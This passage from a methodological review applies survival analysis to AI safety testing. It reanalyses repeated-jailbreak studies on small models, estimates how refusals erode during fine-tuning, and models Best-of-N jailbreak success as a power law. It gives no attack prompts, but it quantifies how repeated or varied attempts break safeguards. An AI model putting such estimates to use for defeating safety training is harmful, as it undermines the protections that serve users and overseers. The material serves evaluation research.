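The Kaplan–Meier method needs a time for every failure. When checkpoints are far apart, testers often use the checkpoint at which they found the failure, or the midpoint of the gap before it. For a failure in the last gap of Zloczower and colleagues' schedule, the recorded time would be step 3,375 using the checkpoint and step 2,834 using the midpoint.

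The choice of event date can change a study's conclusion. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* examined whether recent use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, raised the risk of cognitive impairment in patients whose visits were about three months apart. Dating each impairment at the midpoint between visits gave a hazard ratio of 1.47 (confidence interval 1.09 to 2.00). Dating it at the later visit gave 1.21 (0.87 to 1.68), which is compatible with no effect.

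*Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials* warns that the bias grows with the length of the gap between tests. Malaria trials typically test patients weekly after the first few days, but in the paper's Ugandan data the correction made little difference.

The Turnbull estimator uses only the last test each unit passed, L, and the first test it failed, R, without assigning an exact failure time. If S is the survival curve, the probability that a unit fails between L and R is S(L) − S(R), and the estimator finds the curve that maximizes the product of these probabilities across all units. For a unit that never fails, R is infinite and S(R) is zero. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* uses the method for Ebola survivors, in whom the virus disappears from semen at an unknown time between two tests.

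If all runs share the same checkpoints and none drops out, the estimate is the share of runs still passing at each checkpoint. The method becomes useful when the intervals overlap. In another constructed example, six runs are each due to be tested at steps 100 and 200. Two fail the first test, one passes it and fails the second, and two pass both. The sixth run's checkpoint at step 100 was lost and the run failed at step 200, so it could have first failed at any point up to step 200.

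Turnbull's algorithm can start by assigning half of the uncertain failure to each interval. The first interval then holds 2.5 of the four failures, or 62.5%, so the next round assigns it 62.5% of the uncertain failure. Its share of the four failures rises to 65.6% and converges to two thirds over further rounds. Out of six runs, the first interval ends with 2.67 failures and the second with 1.33, so S(100) = 0.56 and S(200) = 0.33.

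The Turnbull estimate does not show where the survival curve drops within an interval. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* explains that the estimate is defined only at the interval boundaries, and that a straight line between them is an approximation. The estimate's uncertainty also has no simple formula, so it requires a bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* therefore recommends using each interval's midpoint or endpoint as the failure time, which is more practical. For fine-tuning, it is often better to resume training from the last checkpoint that passed and test more often between it and the one that failed.

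Interval censoring also assumes that a failed run stays failed. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, the harmfulness score peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. With a threshold of 0.3, someone who tested only the released model and the final checkpoint would have recorded no failure.

### Topol's test of three small models

Topol presented one of the first survival analyses of jailbreaks at a 2026 workshop on trustworthy language processing. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol tested them on three small models, repeating each prompt unchanged until the model complied or ten attempts had passed. The protocol starts a new conversation for each prompt but is unclear about whether each repetition does too. If earlier refusals stayed in the conversation, they could have influenced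 later replies.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the replies. Its labels matched the human labels in 76.5% of the test cases, and another 6.4% were inconclusive because it labeled the reply general background. The other candidate judge, Qwen3-Next 80B, matched the human labels in 71.6%.

| Model | Prompts broken (of 60) | S(5) | S(10) | Median Topol reports | Median from the survival curve |
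|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | None within ten attempts |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | Between 6 and 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | None within ten attempts |

Phi-3 Mini broke on 16 of the 20 misinformation prompts, ten general-harm prompts and five illegal-activity prompts. Llama broke on four general-harm prompts and one in each of the other two categories. Qwen broke on three misinformation prompts, one illegal-activity prompt and no general-harm prompts. Topol describes Phi-3 Mini's hazard as falling and the other two models' hazards as largely constant.

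The reported medians cannot be right. Llama's survival curve never comes near 0.5, because 90% of prompts were unbroken after ten attempts, so it has no median within the test. Its reported median of 2 can describe only the six prompts that broke. The results by category confirm this. Llama broke on only one misinformation prompt, at some point after attempt 5, so the reported median of 7 for that category must be the attempt at which that prompt broke. Qwen's overall median of 6 is the average of failures at attempts 4 and 8, and no prompt broke at attempt 6.

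According to a note on Topol's results, a dash replaces the median wherever more than half the prompts are censored. Nine of the twelve rows meet that condition, but only one has a dash. Of the eleven medians reported, only Phi-3 Mini's median of 1 for misinformation could be correct.

The error hides the study's main finding. After ten attempts, 90% of Llama's prompts were unbroken, compared with only 48% of Phi-3 Mini's, yet the two models' medians suggest that they last equally long. The survival probabilities are sound. Every censored prompt received the full ten attempts, so each probability is the share of prompts still unbroken.

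Topol compared the models with the log-rank test, which checks whether two groups could have the same hazard throughout. Suppose two models start with 60 prompts each, and at the first attempt 12 break on one model and three on the other. With equal hazards, 7.5 of the 15 failures would be expected on each. At the second attempt 48 and 57 prompts remain, so if seven break, the expected numbers are 3.2 and 3.8. The test adds up the observed failures O and the expected failures E for each group over all attempts, and then calculates

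χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

For two groups, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues describe, 54 patients relapsed with chemotherapy and radiotherapy, where 70.6 were expected, and 70 relapsed with radiotherapy alone, where 53.4 were expected. These counts give a statistic of 9.1.

Topol's statistic is 24.9 for Phi-3 Mini against Llama and 31.2 for Phi-3 Mini against Qwen (both p < 0.0001), but only 0.49 for Llama against Qwen (p = 0.48). Four of the nine comparisons within categories are significant. Phi-3 Mini differs from both other models on misinformation (25.7 and 20.7) and from Qwen on general harm (13.2). The fourth is Llama against Qwen on general harm (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence because the study makes twelve comparisons without correcting for their number. No difference is significant for illegal activities. The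 test also treats the prompts given to different models as unrelated, although all three received the same 60, so comparing the models prompt by prompt would use the data better.

Phi-3 Mini's weakness is clear, but the few failures recorded for Llama (six) and Qwen (four) may not be real. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, independently each time, ten attempts at each of 60 prompts would produce about six false failures even if every reply were safe. Reading the ten flagged replies would show whether the failures are real.

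### Restricted mean survival time

When fewer than half the units fail, testers can report the restricted mean survival time, the average time survived up to a chosen horizon. A unit that fails contributes its failure time, and a unit that outlasts the horizon contributes the horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, show that this average equals the area under the survival curve up to the horizon. In the constructed example of ten runs, with a horizon of 300 steps, the area is

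40 × 1 + 30 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.583 + 100 × 0.438 = 192 steps.

When time is measured in whole attempts and the horizon is ten, the area under the survival curve is S(0) + S(1) + … + S(9). Topol gives the survival probability only at attempts 5 and 10, but a survival curve can't rise, so these two values bound the others. The area, which is the restricted mean, therefore lies between 9.2 and 9.6 attempts for Llama, between 5.8 and 7.8 for Phi-3 Mini, and between 9.6 and 9.8 for Qwen. Unlike the reported medians, these ranges clearly separate Phi-3 Mini from the other two models.

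The average number of calls that *Fair ASR* recommends is also a restricted mean. Talokar and colleagues add up 1 − S(t) over all ten strategies, so their measure, unlike a restricted mean, is higher for weaker models.

A restricted mean can't be interpreted without its horizon, because a mean of 9.5 attempts describes a very different model when the horizon is ten attempts than when it is a hundred. Royston and Parmar therefore require the horizon to be stated, and they allow other horizons as a further check. They also caution that measuring the area directly under a Kaplan–Meier curve can be unreliable, and prefer to fit a smooth curve first. If no unit leaves the study without failing before the horizon, a plain average of the restricted times is enough.

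### When testers stop early

Kaplan–Meier and Turnbull estimates assume that a unit that leaves the test is as likely to fail later as those that remain. Censoring that meets this condition is called non-informative. The assumption usually holds when a machine fault ends a run, but often does not when a tester gives up on a prompt.

Suppose 100 prompts each have a budget of ten attempts. Half have a 20% chance of breaking at each attempt, and the other half never break. About 55% should survive all ten. Now suppose testers recognise the firm refusals and abandon the 50 unbreakable prompts after two attempts. Estimated survival at that point is 82%, which is correct. From then on, only breakable prompts are still being tested, and the estimator applies their 20% risk to the abandoned prompts as well, so estimated survival falls to 14% by attempt 10.

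Survival estimates can also be too high if a developer halts fine-tuning runs as soon as refusals begin to weaken, because the runs closest to failing then leave the data.

Testers can prevent both errors by fixing the budget in advance and spending all of it on every unit that hasn't failed. Topol did this with ten attempts per prompt, and Zloczower and colleagues trained every run for three full passes without early stopping. Budgets may differ between prompts if testers set them by a known rule, as Davidov and colleagues do. Topol calls the study's censoring informative, but apparently in the everyday sense that testers learn something from a prompt that survives, since the paper later assumes non-informative censoring. Topol also suggests that testers save computing by identifying prompts with a high early hazard instead of running long trials. If they then cut the other prompts short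 and pooled the results, the censoring would be informative in the statistical sense.

*Survival Analysis Part IV* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests repeating the analysis with different assumed failure times for units that left early. In the example, survival at attempt 10 is 55% if the abandoned prompts never break, but only 5% if they all break at the next attempt. This range is too wide for the data to answer the question. Clark and colleagues consider avoiding drop-out by far the best solution, and ask researchers to report when and why it occurs.

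Weighting can correct the estimate if some units similar to those that left stayed in the test. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes inverse probability of censoring weighting, which estimates each unit's chance of remaining under observation and gives more weight to those that were likely to leave but stayed. Weighting cannot help when testers abandon every hard prompt, because none remains to represent those dropped. But if they continued with ten of the 50 hard prompts, chosen at random, and counted each as five, the estimate would return to about 55% and they would still save 320 attempts.

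## Testing whether the hazard is constant

A survival curve covers only the attempts or training steps tested. To predict what happens beyond them, testers have to assume a shape for the hazard. If they recorded enough failures, they can check part of that assumption against the data.

### The candidate models

Each common hazard shape has a formula with one or more adjustable numbers, called parameters, which testers estimate from the data.

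| Model | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) | Shape of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | λ | exp(−λt) | Constant |
| Weibull | (k/a) × (t/a)^(k−1) | exp(−(t/a)^k) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Gompertz | λ × exp(θt) | exp(−(λ/θ) × (exp(θt) − 1)) | Falls if θ < 0, rises if θ > 0 |
| Log-logistic | (k/a) × (t/a)^(k−1) / (1 + (t/a)^k) | 1 / (1 + (t/a)^k) | Falls if k ≤ 1, rises and then falls if k > 1 |
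| Piecewise constant | λ₁, λ₂, … in successive intervals | exp(−Σ λⱼ × time spent in interval j) | Any shape, in steps |
| Some units never fail | (1 − π) × S₁(t) × h₁(t) / S(t) | π + (1 − π) × S₁(t) | Falls if the other units have a constant hazard |

In these formulas, λ sets the level of the hazard, a sets the time scale, and k and θ set the shape. In the last row, π is the share of units that never fail, and S₁ and h₁ are the survival function and hazard of the rest.

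When time is measured in whole attempts, the exponential model becomes the geometric one, S(t) = (1 − p)^t. The other survival formulas still work if testers evaluate them only at whole numbers.

The Weibull model is the usual alternative to a constant hazard because it adds only one parameter. Its hazard changes by a factor of 2^(k−1) each time t doubles. With k = 2 the hazard doubles, and with k = 0.5 it drops to 71% of its earlier value. The Gompertz hazard changes by the same factor at every step. If θ is negative, the hazard falls so quickly that survival levels off above zero, at exp(−λ/|θ|).

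A log-logistic model with k above 1 suits a process whose hazard rises to a peak and then falls. With k = 2, the hazard peaks at t = a, which is also the median survival time. Li and colleagues used both the Weibull and log-logistic models for their conversation data. The piecewise model restricts the hazard's shape the least. Its hazard estimate for each interval is the number of failures in that interval divided by the total time units spent at risk in it.

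### Plots and tests

A plot often reveals a poor model before any calculation. *Survival Analysis Part III* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) cautions that data usually give a poor estimate of the hazard itself, so it is better to plot the cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t). If the hazard is constant, this plot is a straight line from the origin. It bends upwards if the hazard rises and flattens if the hazard falls.

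Plotting ln H(t) against ln t gives a straight line with slope k for any Weibull model. A slope of 1 means the hazard is constant. For a log-logistic model, plotting ln((1 − S)/S) against ln t gives a straight line.

The likelihood-ratio test turns the comparison into a number. It applies when one model is a special case of another, as the exponential is of the Weibull. Testers fit both models and compare the logarithms of their likelihoods. The test statistic is

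LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the larger model − log-likelihood of the smaller model).

The larger model always fits at least as well, so the test is whether it fits better than chance would explain. With one extra parameter, the 5% threshold is 3.84, as in the log-rank test for two groups. This threshold doesn't apply directly to a test of whether some units never fail, because the share of such units can't be negative.

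Akaike's information criterion (AIC) can also compare models that are not special cases of each other, such as the Weibull and the log-logistic. It is 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood), and a lower value is better. A lower AIC shows only that a model did better than the others compared, and all of them, including the best, may fit the data badly.

Both methods work with censored data, however unevenly the checkpoints are spaced.

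### A worked test on Phi-3 Mini

Topol reported S(5) = 0.57 and S(10) = 0.48 for the 60 prompts repeated on Phi-3 Mini. Rounded to whole prompts, 26 of the 60 broke in the first five attempts, and five of the remaining 34 broke in the next five.

If the hazard were constant, the second five attempts would break the same share of prompts as the first five. Survival at attempt 10 would then be 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32, far below the observed 0.48. The average hazard per attempt was 1 − (34/60)^(1/5) = 10.7% in the first block and 1 − (29/34)^(1/5) = 3.1% in the second. (The rounded survival figures give 10.6% and 3.4%.)

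The cumulative hazard shows the same pattern. It reaches 0.57 at attempt 5 and only 0.73 at attempt 10, whereas a constant hazard would have doubled it to 1.14. The slope on the log–log plot between these attempts is ln(0.727/0.568) / ln 2 = 0.36, well below 1.

For the likelihood-ratio test, let q be the probability that a prompt breaks during a block of five attempts. A block that starts with n prompts and breaks d of them contributes

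d × ln q + (n − d) × ln(1 − q)

to the log-likelihood. Under a constant hazard both blocks share one value of q, and the best estimate is 31/94, or 33%. The log-likelihood is then −59.60. Allowing each block its own value, 43% and 15%, raises it to −55.25. The statistic is 2 × 4.35 = 8.7 on one degree of freedom, which gives p = 0.003. The AIC agrees, at 121.2 for the constant hazard and 114.5 for the two-block model.

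A constant hazard common to all 60 prompts therefore describes Phi-3 Mini poorly, and Topol is right that the hazard falls. But this doesn't show that any single prompt became harder to break, because the hazard for the whole set can fall as the easy prompts break first. The judge could also have contributed to the fall if it consistently misclassified the replies to certain prompts, since it would have recorded those prompts as broken at the first attempt.

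Phi-3 Mini's risk was higher in the first five attempts than in the next five. If repeated requests had weakened the model's guardrails, its hazard would have risen. These figures therefore don't support Topol's interpretation of the high hazard in attempts 1 to 6 as a critical window in which the guardrails weaken.

### Why six failures are too few

Topol calls the hazards of the other two models "largely constant", but the hazard of one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, fell proportionally more than Phi-3 Mini's. Llama broke on five of 60 prompts in the first five attempts and on one of the remaining 55 in the next five, so its average hazard fell from 1.7% to 0.4% per attempt.

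The same test gives a statistic of 2.7 and p = 0.10, so the data don't rule out a constant hazard. But they don't support one either, because the approximate 95% interval for the risk in the second block is wide, running from about one fortieth of the risk in the first block to almost twice as much. The data are compatible with a hazard that falls almost to zero, stays level or rises.

If Llama's true hazard fell as steeply as these figures suggest, a test with 60 prompts would miss the decline about half the time or more. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 175 prompts.

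Qwen3-4B failed on four prompts, two in each block. This is consistent with a constant hazard, but also with a later risk anywhere from about one seventh to seven times the earlier one. Topol suggests Qwen for longer-running applications because of its relatively constant, low hazard. There is some evidence that the hazard is low, since 56 of 60 prompts survived ten attempts, but almost none that it is constant. Topol also reports falling hazards for all three models on prompts about illegal activities, but Llama and Qwen each failed on only one of those prompts, which is too few to show a trend.

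The number of failures, rather than the number of prompts, limits what a survival analysis can show. Bradburn and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a model needs at least ten failures for each explanatory factor. For a constant hazard, *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?* (Kearns, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard error as the estimated hazard divided by the square root of the number of failures. Six failures therefore leave a relative standard error of about 41%, even when the hazard is known to be constant.

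### Models that fit equally well can predict different futures

Rejecting a constant hazard doesn't settle which falling hazard is right. Five of the candidate models can reproduce both of Phi-3 Mini's survival figures exactly. Each has two parameters, so they have the same likelihood and the same AIC, but they disagree widely about what would happen with a larger budget:

| Model fitted to Phi-3 Mini | Predicted share unbroken after 100 attempts |
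|---|---|
| Two blocks, with the second hazard continuing | 3% |
| Weibull, k = 0.36 | 19% |
| Log-logistic, k = 0.48 | 24% |
| Gompertz | 45% |
| 46% of prompts never break, the rest face 28% per attempt | 46% |

Knowing the attempt at which each prompt broke would help separate some of these curves within the first ten attempts, but it could not show which one still holds at attempt 100.

Fitting a single model hides this uncertainty. Kearns and colleagues fitted seven models to each of four constructed datasets, each with 400 patients followed for at most a year. For the same dataset, the estimated uncertainty about mean survival differed by up to sevenfold between models. Under the exponential model, uncertainty about the hazard doesn't grow with distance from the data, because the model assumes a constant hazard.

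The curve can level off even when no units are immune, although a plateau is easily mistaken for proof that some are. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated two groups of 2,500 patients from a hazard that rises and falls in waves, and stopped observation during a quiet period, between times 2 and 3. The curves levelled off, and standard tests indicated both a plateau and sufficient follow-up. The fitted model put the immune share at 56% in one group and 54% in the other, though the true share was zero. When they extended observation to a later quiet period, the estimate dropped to 25%, and the tests again supported it.

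Fine-tuning can produce the same illusion when the learning rate decays towards zero at the end of a run, or when checkpoints are far apart. Claiming that some prompts never break requires a reason beyond the flat curve, such as a filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model.

### What an average harmfulness curve shows

Most fine-tuning studies plot average harmfulness, or the share of harmful prompts the model answers, against training steps. Such a curve equals 1 − S(t) only if testers score each prompt as failed or not failed and a failed prompt stays failed. Otherwise the curve doesn't determine the hazard.

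Suppose 20 of 100 prompts have failed at one checkpoint and 30 at the next. If failed prompts never recover, 10 of the remaining 80 failed between checkpoints, and the hazard is 12.5%. But if half of the earlier failures recovered, 20 of the 80 failed, and the hazard is 25%.

Recovery can also create a false plateau. Suppose each working prompt has a 5% chance of failing at every checkpoint, and each failed prompt has a 50% chance of recovering at the next. The share of prompts in a failed state climbs quickly and settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. The plateau looks like a falling hazard, but the risk to a prompt that hasn't yet failed stays at 5% throughout. By the twentieth checkpoint, 64% of prompts have failed at least once.

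Reliability engineers make a similar distinction. The NIST handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* uses "hazard rate" only for the first failures of components that are not repaired. For systems that are repaired and returned to service, it uses the rate at which failures occur. A fine-tuning study that saves each prompt's result at every checkpoint can report both the hazard of first failure and the share of prompts in a failed state.

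If only the average is available, it is better to treat it as degradation, a gradual loss of performance. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, define the failure time in that case as

T = min{t : D(t) ≥ D₀},

where D(t) is the damage at time t and D₀ is a threshold chosen in advance. One of their examples concerns 15 lasers that need more and more current to keep their light constant, where a 10% increase counts as failure. They warn that different thresholds on the same paths can produce very different distributions of failure times.

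Under this definition the unit is the training run, and the hazard across runs can have a different shape from the hazard measured across prompts. For example, suppose average harmfulness grows from zero at a constant rate in every run, with rates between 0.08 and 0.12 per 100 steps. With a threshold of 0.3, the fastest run fails at step 250 and the slowest at step 375. The hazard across runs is therefore zero until step 250 and then rises steeply, even though harmfulness grows steadily within each run.

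### How to read a published curve

Despite these limits, the shape of a curve roughly indicates the hazard. The examples below show the percentage of prompts that a model still refuses at four equally spaced checkpoints.

| Pattern | Still refused | Apparent hazard per interval | Suggested shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delay, then a rise in failures | 100, 98, 90, 70 | 2%, 8%, 22% | Rising |
| Steady proportional loss | 100, 80, 64, 51 | 20%, 20%, 20% | Constant |
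| A fast drop, then a plateau | 100, 60, 52, 50 | 40%, 13%, 4% | Falling |

The hazard is constant only if the model loses the same proportion of its remaining prompts at each step. A model that goes from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40% loses the same number of prompts each time, but from a shrinking pool, so its hazard rises from 20% to 25% and then 33%.

Many studies space their checkpoints or their horizontal axis logarithmically, so each gap covers more steps than the last. On such an axis, a constant hazard produces an S-shaped curve with a long flat start, which looks like a delay followed by a collapse. The reader should convert the checkpoints back to ordinary steps, or better, to the running sum of the learning rate, before judging the curve's shape.

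A delay also has several possible causes. Damage that grows with the fourth power of training time would reach only one sixteenth of its final size halfway through training, and a test could easily miss it. A learning rate warmup can produce the same flat start. But if the first checkpoint comes late, the measurements may miss an early delay, and a rising hazard can look like an immediate drop.

No published study appears to have fitted a survival model to fine-tuning steps, so any hazard shape inferred from a published fine-tuning curve is an interpretation of the data, not a finding of the original study.

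### Forgetting in image classifiers

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, a study outside safety, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on 2,064 retinal scans and on 11,788 photographs of birds. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they checked whether the model classified each training image correctly. They tested several decay curves against these results.

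For each image, they fitted three curves to its record from the first correct answer onwards:

- an exponential, exp(−λt), which corresponds to a constant hazard
- an exponential with a floor, c + (1 − c) × exp(−λt), which levels off at c
- a power law, (1 + t)^(−a), which falls more slowly later on

They measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that predicts no better than the image's average. The exponential scored between −0.08 and 0.00 across the four combinations of model and dataset. The power law was negative in three of the four. The version with a floor was positive in all four, but never above 0.09, even with an extra parameter.

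The curves failed because they can only fall, and forgetting was rarely permanent. Between 55% and 77% of images were never forgotten once learned. Most of the others alternated between right and wrong, and only 0.1% to 0.8% of all images were forgotten for good. Among images forgotten at least once, the chance of forgetting a correct image was 2% to 5% per epoch, while the chance of relearning a forgotten one was 47% to 70%.

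In the same study, counting every never-forgotten image as a perfect fit would have raised the exponential's R² to between 0.52 and 0.77, but that score would mostly measure how many images were never forgotten. A safety test in which most prompts never fail could make a bad model appear to fit in the same way.

Refusals may recover less often than these images did. The classifiers had repeated chances to relearn the images because they saw them in every epoch, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests paired with refusals. The study doesn't show how often recovery happens in language models, but it is a reason to record the model's response to each prompt at every checkpoint and check for recovery before fitting a decay curve.

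### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The longest argument over hazard shapes in AI is about capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how an agent's success rate declines as tasks take humans longer. Using METR's suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, Ord proposed in 2025 that agents have a constant hazard per minute of human working time.

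If the hazard is constant, survival is exponential, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered this close enough to 32% given the noise. Comparing the curves by eye, he judged that exponential curves fitted about as well overall as METR's log-logistic ones, which need an extra parameter, and he called for a formal test.

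A re-analysis with Weibull curves changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that every model had an estimated shape parameter k significantly below 1. Most were near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds if the hazard were constant.

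The log-logistic model fitted slightly better still, and its estimate of the 99% length was about 20 times the Weibull estimate. Ord concluded that the data were not enough to choose between them, so estimates of how long agents can work at high reliability were deeply uncertain. The same difficulty arises when a safety test has to estimate rare failures from a record of common ones.

Other studies found the opposite trend. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that accelerates as agents work, and advises companies to expect less from them than a constant hazard would predict. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴ = 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. The average across all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5%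 on long ones, which is higher than the 34% a constant hazard predicts. Differences in ability between the models probably explain some of that gap, but the averages give little support to a general rise in the hazard.

The newest analysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), shows why the fitted value of k could not settle whether the hazard is constant within tasks. Simulated agents with a constant hazard within every task produced a fitted k of 0.53 rather than 1 when the tasks varied in difficulty. The paper then uses repeated runs of the same task to measure the hazard within tasks. Under a Weibull hazard, surviving two independent runs of a task of length t is as hard as surviving one run of an otherwise equally difficult task of length 2^(1/k) × t, which is twice as long if k = 1. The distance between the curves for one success and two successes therefore gives k.

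The method found no model in METR's data whose hazard clearly fell within tasks. For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, the confidence intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when the analysis compared only runs launched at different times. In the second release, this comparison was possible for five models, and three of them showed the same result. But when the analysis of that release used only tasks whose human times METR had measured directly, the confidence intervals did not indicate a rising hazard for any of its ten leading models.

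These results also depend on the assumption that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If longer tasks are harder from the start, k describes how difficulty grows with length rather than how risk changes during the work. METR's data can't separate the two explanations because no task appears at more than one length. Safety tests can avoid this problem by following the same prompt across attempts or the same training run across checkpoints.

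## Telling a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard prompts

Phi-3 Mini's hazard may have fallen only because the easy prompts broke first, leaving the hard ones. This selection effect can be large even when no individual prompt's risk changes.

Suppose a tester repeats 100 prompts. On each attempt, half of them have a 30% chance of breaking the model's safety training, and the other half have a 2% chance.

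| Attempt | Easy prompts left | Hard prompts left | Hazard for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 16.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 49 | 13.7% |
| 6 | 8.4 | 45.2 | 6.4% |
| 11 | 1.4 | 40.9 | 2.9% |
| 21 | 0.04 | 33.4 | 2.0% |

Statisticians call unmeasured differences of this kind frailty. The hazard for the whole set, or pooled hazard, is the average risk of the prompts that remain. If each prompt's risk is constant and v(t) is the variance of the risks among the prompts facing attempt t, then

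h(t + 1) = h(t) − v(t) / (1 − h(t)).

At the first attempt the average risk is 0.16 and the variance is 0.0196, so the hazard drops by 0.0196/0.84, or 2.3 percentage points. A variance can't be negative, so a mixture of constant risks can't make the pooled hazard rise. If the pooled hazard rises by more than chance would explain, some prompts must have become easier to break.

A falling hazard is harder to interpret. The last column of the table would look the same if all 100 prompts started with a risk of 16% and each became safer with every refusal. Records of first failures can't distinguish this from a mixture of easy and hard prompts, however many prompts the tester adds, because each prompt gives only one failure time.

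### The beta-geometric model

The risks of real prompts usually spread over a continuous range rather than falling into two groups. The beta distribution is a common way to describe this spread. Its density at risk p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a + b). A small value of a puts many prompts close to zero risk.

A prompt with constant risk p survives t attempts with probability (1 − p)^t. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives

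S(t) = B(a, b + t) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density add up to 1. A property of this function is that each further attempt multiplies survival by a simple fraction:

S(t) = S(t − 1) × (b + t − 1) / (a + b + t − 1).

The hazard is 1 minus that fraction:

h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1).

In the beta-geometric model with a = 0.5 and b = 4.5, the hazard is 10% at attempt 1, 3.6% at attempt 10 and 0.5% at attempt 100. About 55% of prompts survive ten attempts and 20% survive a hundred. Under a constant hazard of 10%, 35% would survive ten attempts and about 3 in 100,000 would survive a hundred.

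The formula also gives a tester's best estimate of a prompt's risk after a run of refusals. Before any attempt, the estimate is a/(a + b). After t − 1 refusals in a row, it is a/(a + b + t − 1), which equals the hazard. The estimate falls because each refusal is evidence that the prompt was hard from the start.

A model's past resistance to a prompt therefore helps predict how it will respond to that prompt again, but is little help in predicting its response to a different one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for every attempt. The risk is then a/(a + b) on every attempt. In the example above, ten attempts at ten different requests would produce at least one harmful reply 65% of the time, compared with 45% for ten attempts at the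 same request. A company that counts time until the first harmful reply to any request could therefore see a constant hazard, while a tester who repeats each request to the same model sees a falling one.

### Exponential for each prompt, a power law for the average

In 2024, two groups of researchers found the same pattern in repeated sampling. *Large Language Monkeys* gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gave an automated attack up to 10,000 attempts at each harmful request. In both, the average success rate after t attempts roughly followed

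−ln(success rate) = c × t^(−m),

where c and m are constants fitted to each model. A relationship of this form, with t raised to a fixed power, is a power law. When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems or requests still unbroken, so that share also shrinks as a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is puzzling. If attempts at one item are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is eventually much faster than any power law. They plotted a curve for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and found the exponential shape in both sets. The average over items still followed a power law for most models.

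They explain the power law by the distribution of p, the success probability of each item. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent m if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(m−1). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average implies such a density. Each item's failure rate falls exponentially, but some items always have a p so small that their failure rates have barely begun to fall, and these items dominate the average at large budgets.

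The proof shows that the average is exponential if every item has the same risk, or if risks vary but none lies below some minimum. If risks are spread evenly from zero upwards, the exponent is 1. If they follow a beta distribution, the exponent is its parameter a, so the beta-geometric model is an example of the general result.

The table gives the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the 2024 jailbreak data for text prompts. The success rates are calculated from their fitted curves.

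| Model | Exponent m | After 1 attempt | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| Claude Opus | 0.448 | 7.2% | 72% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

(The paper prints the second model as "Claude 3.5 Opus", probably an error for Claude 3 Opus.)

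If the hazard were constant, an attack that broke 14% of requests in 100 attempts would break practically all of them in 10,000, but the curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro reaches only 55%. Once most requests have broken, halving the number still unbroken means multiplying the total attempts by about 4 when m is 0.492 and by about 15 when m is 0.256.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has no power-law exponent because its curve fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of requests on which it almost always failed to slow the average's fall.

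The exponent depends on the requests as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may appear partly because benchmark designers choose items with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. The same model could have a different exponent on a benchmark with fewer very hard requests.

For jailbreaks, the evidence that each request's risk is constant is weaker than the individual curves suggest. The mathematics data contain 10,000 independent attempts per problem, but the jailbreak researchers stopped at the first success. They also drew attempts in batches of 60, which complicates the assumption that attempts are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge both points in an appendix and consider them a minor correction to their main argument.

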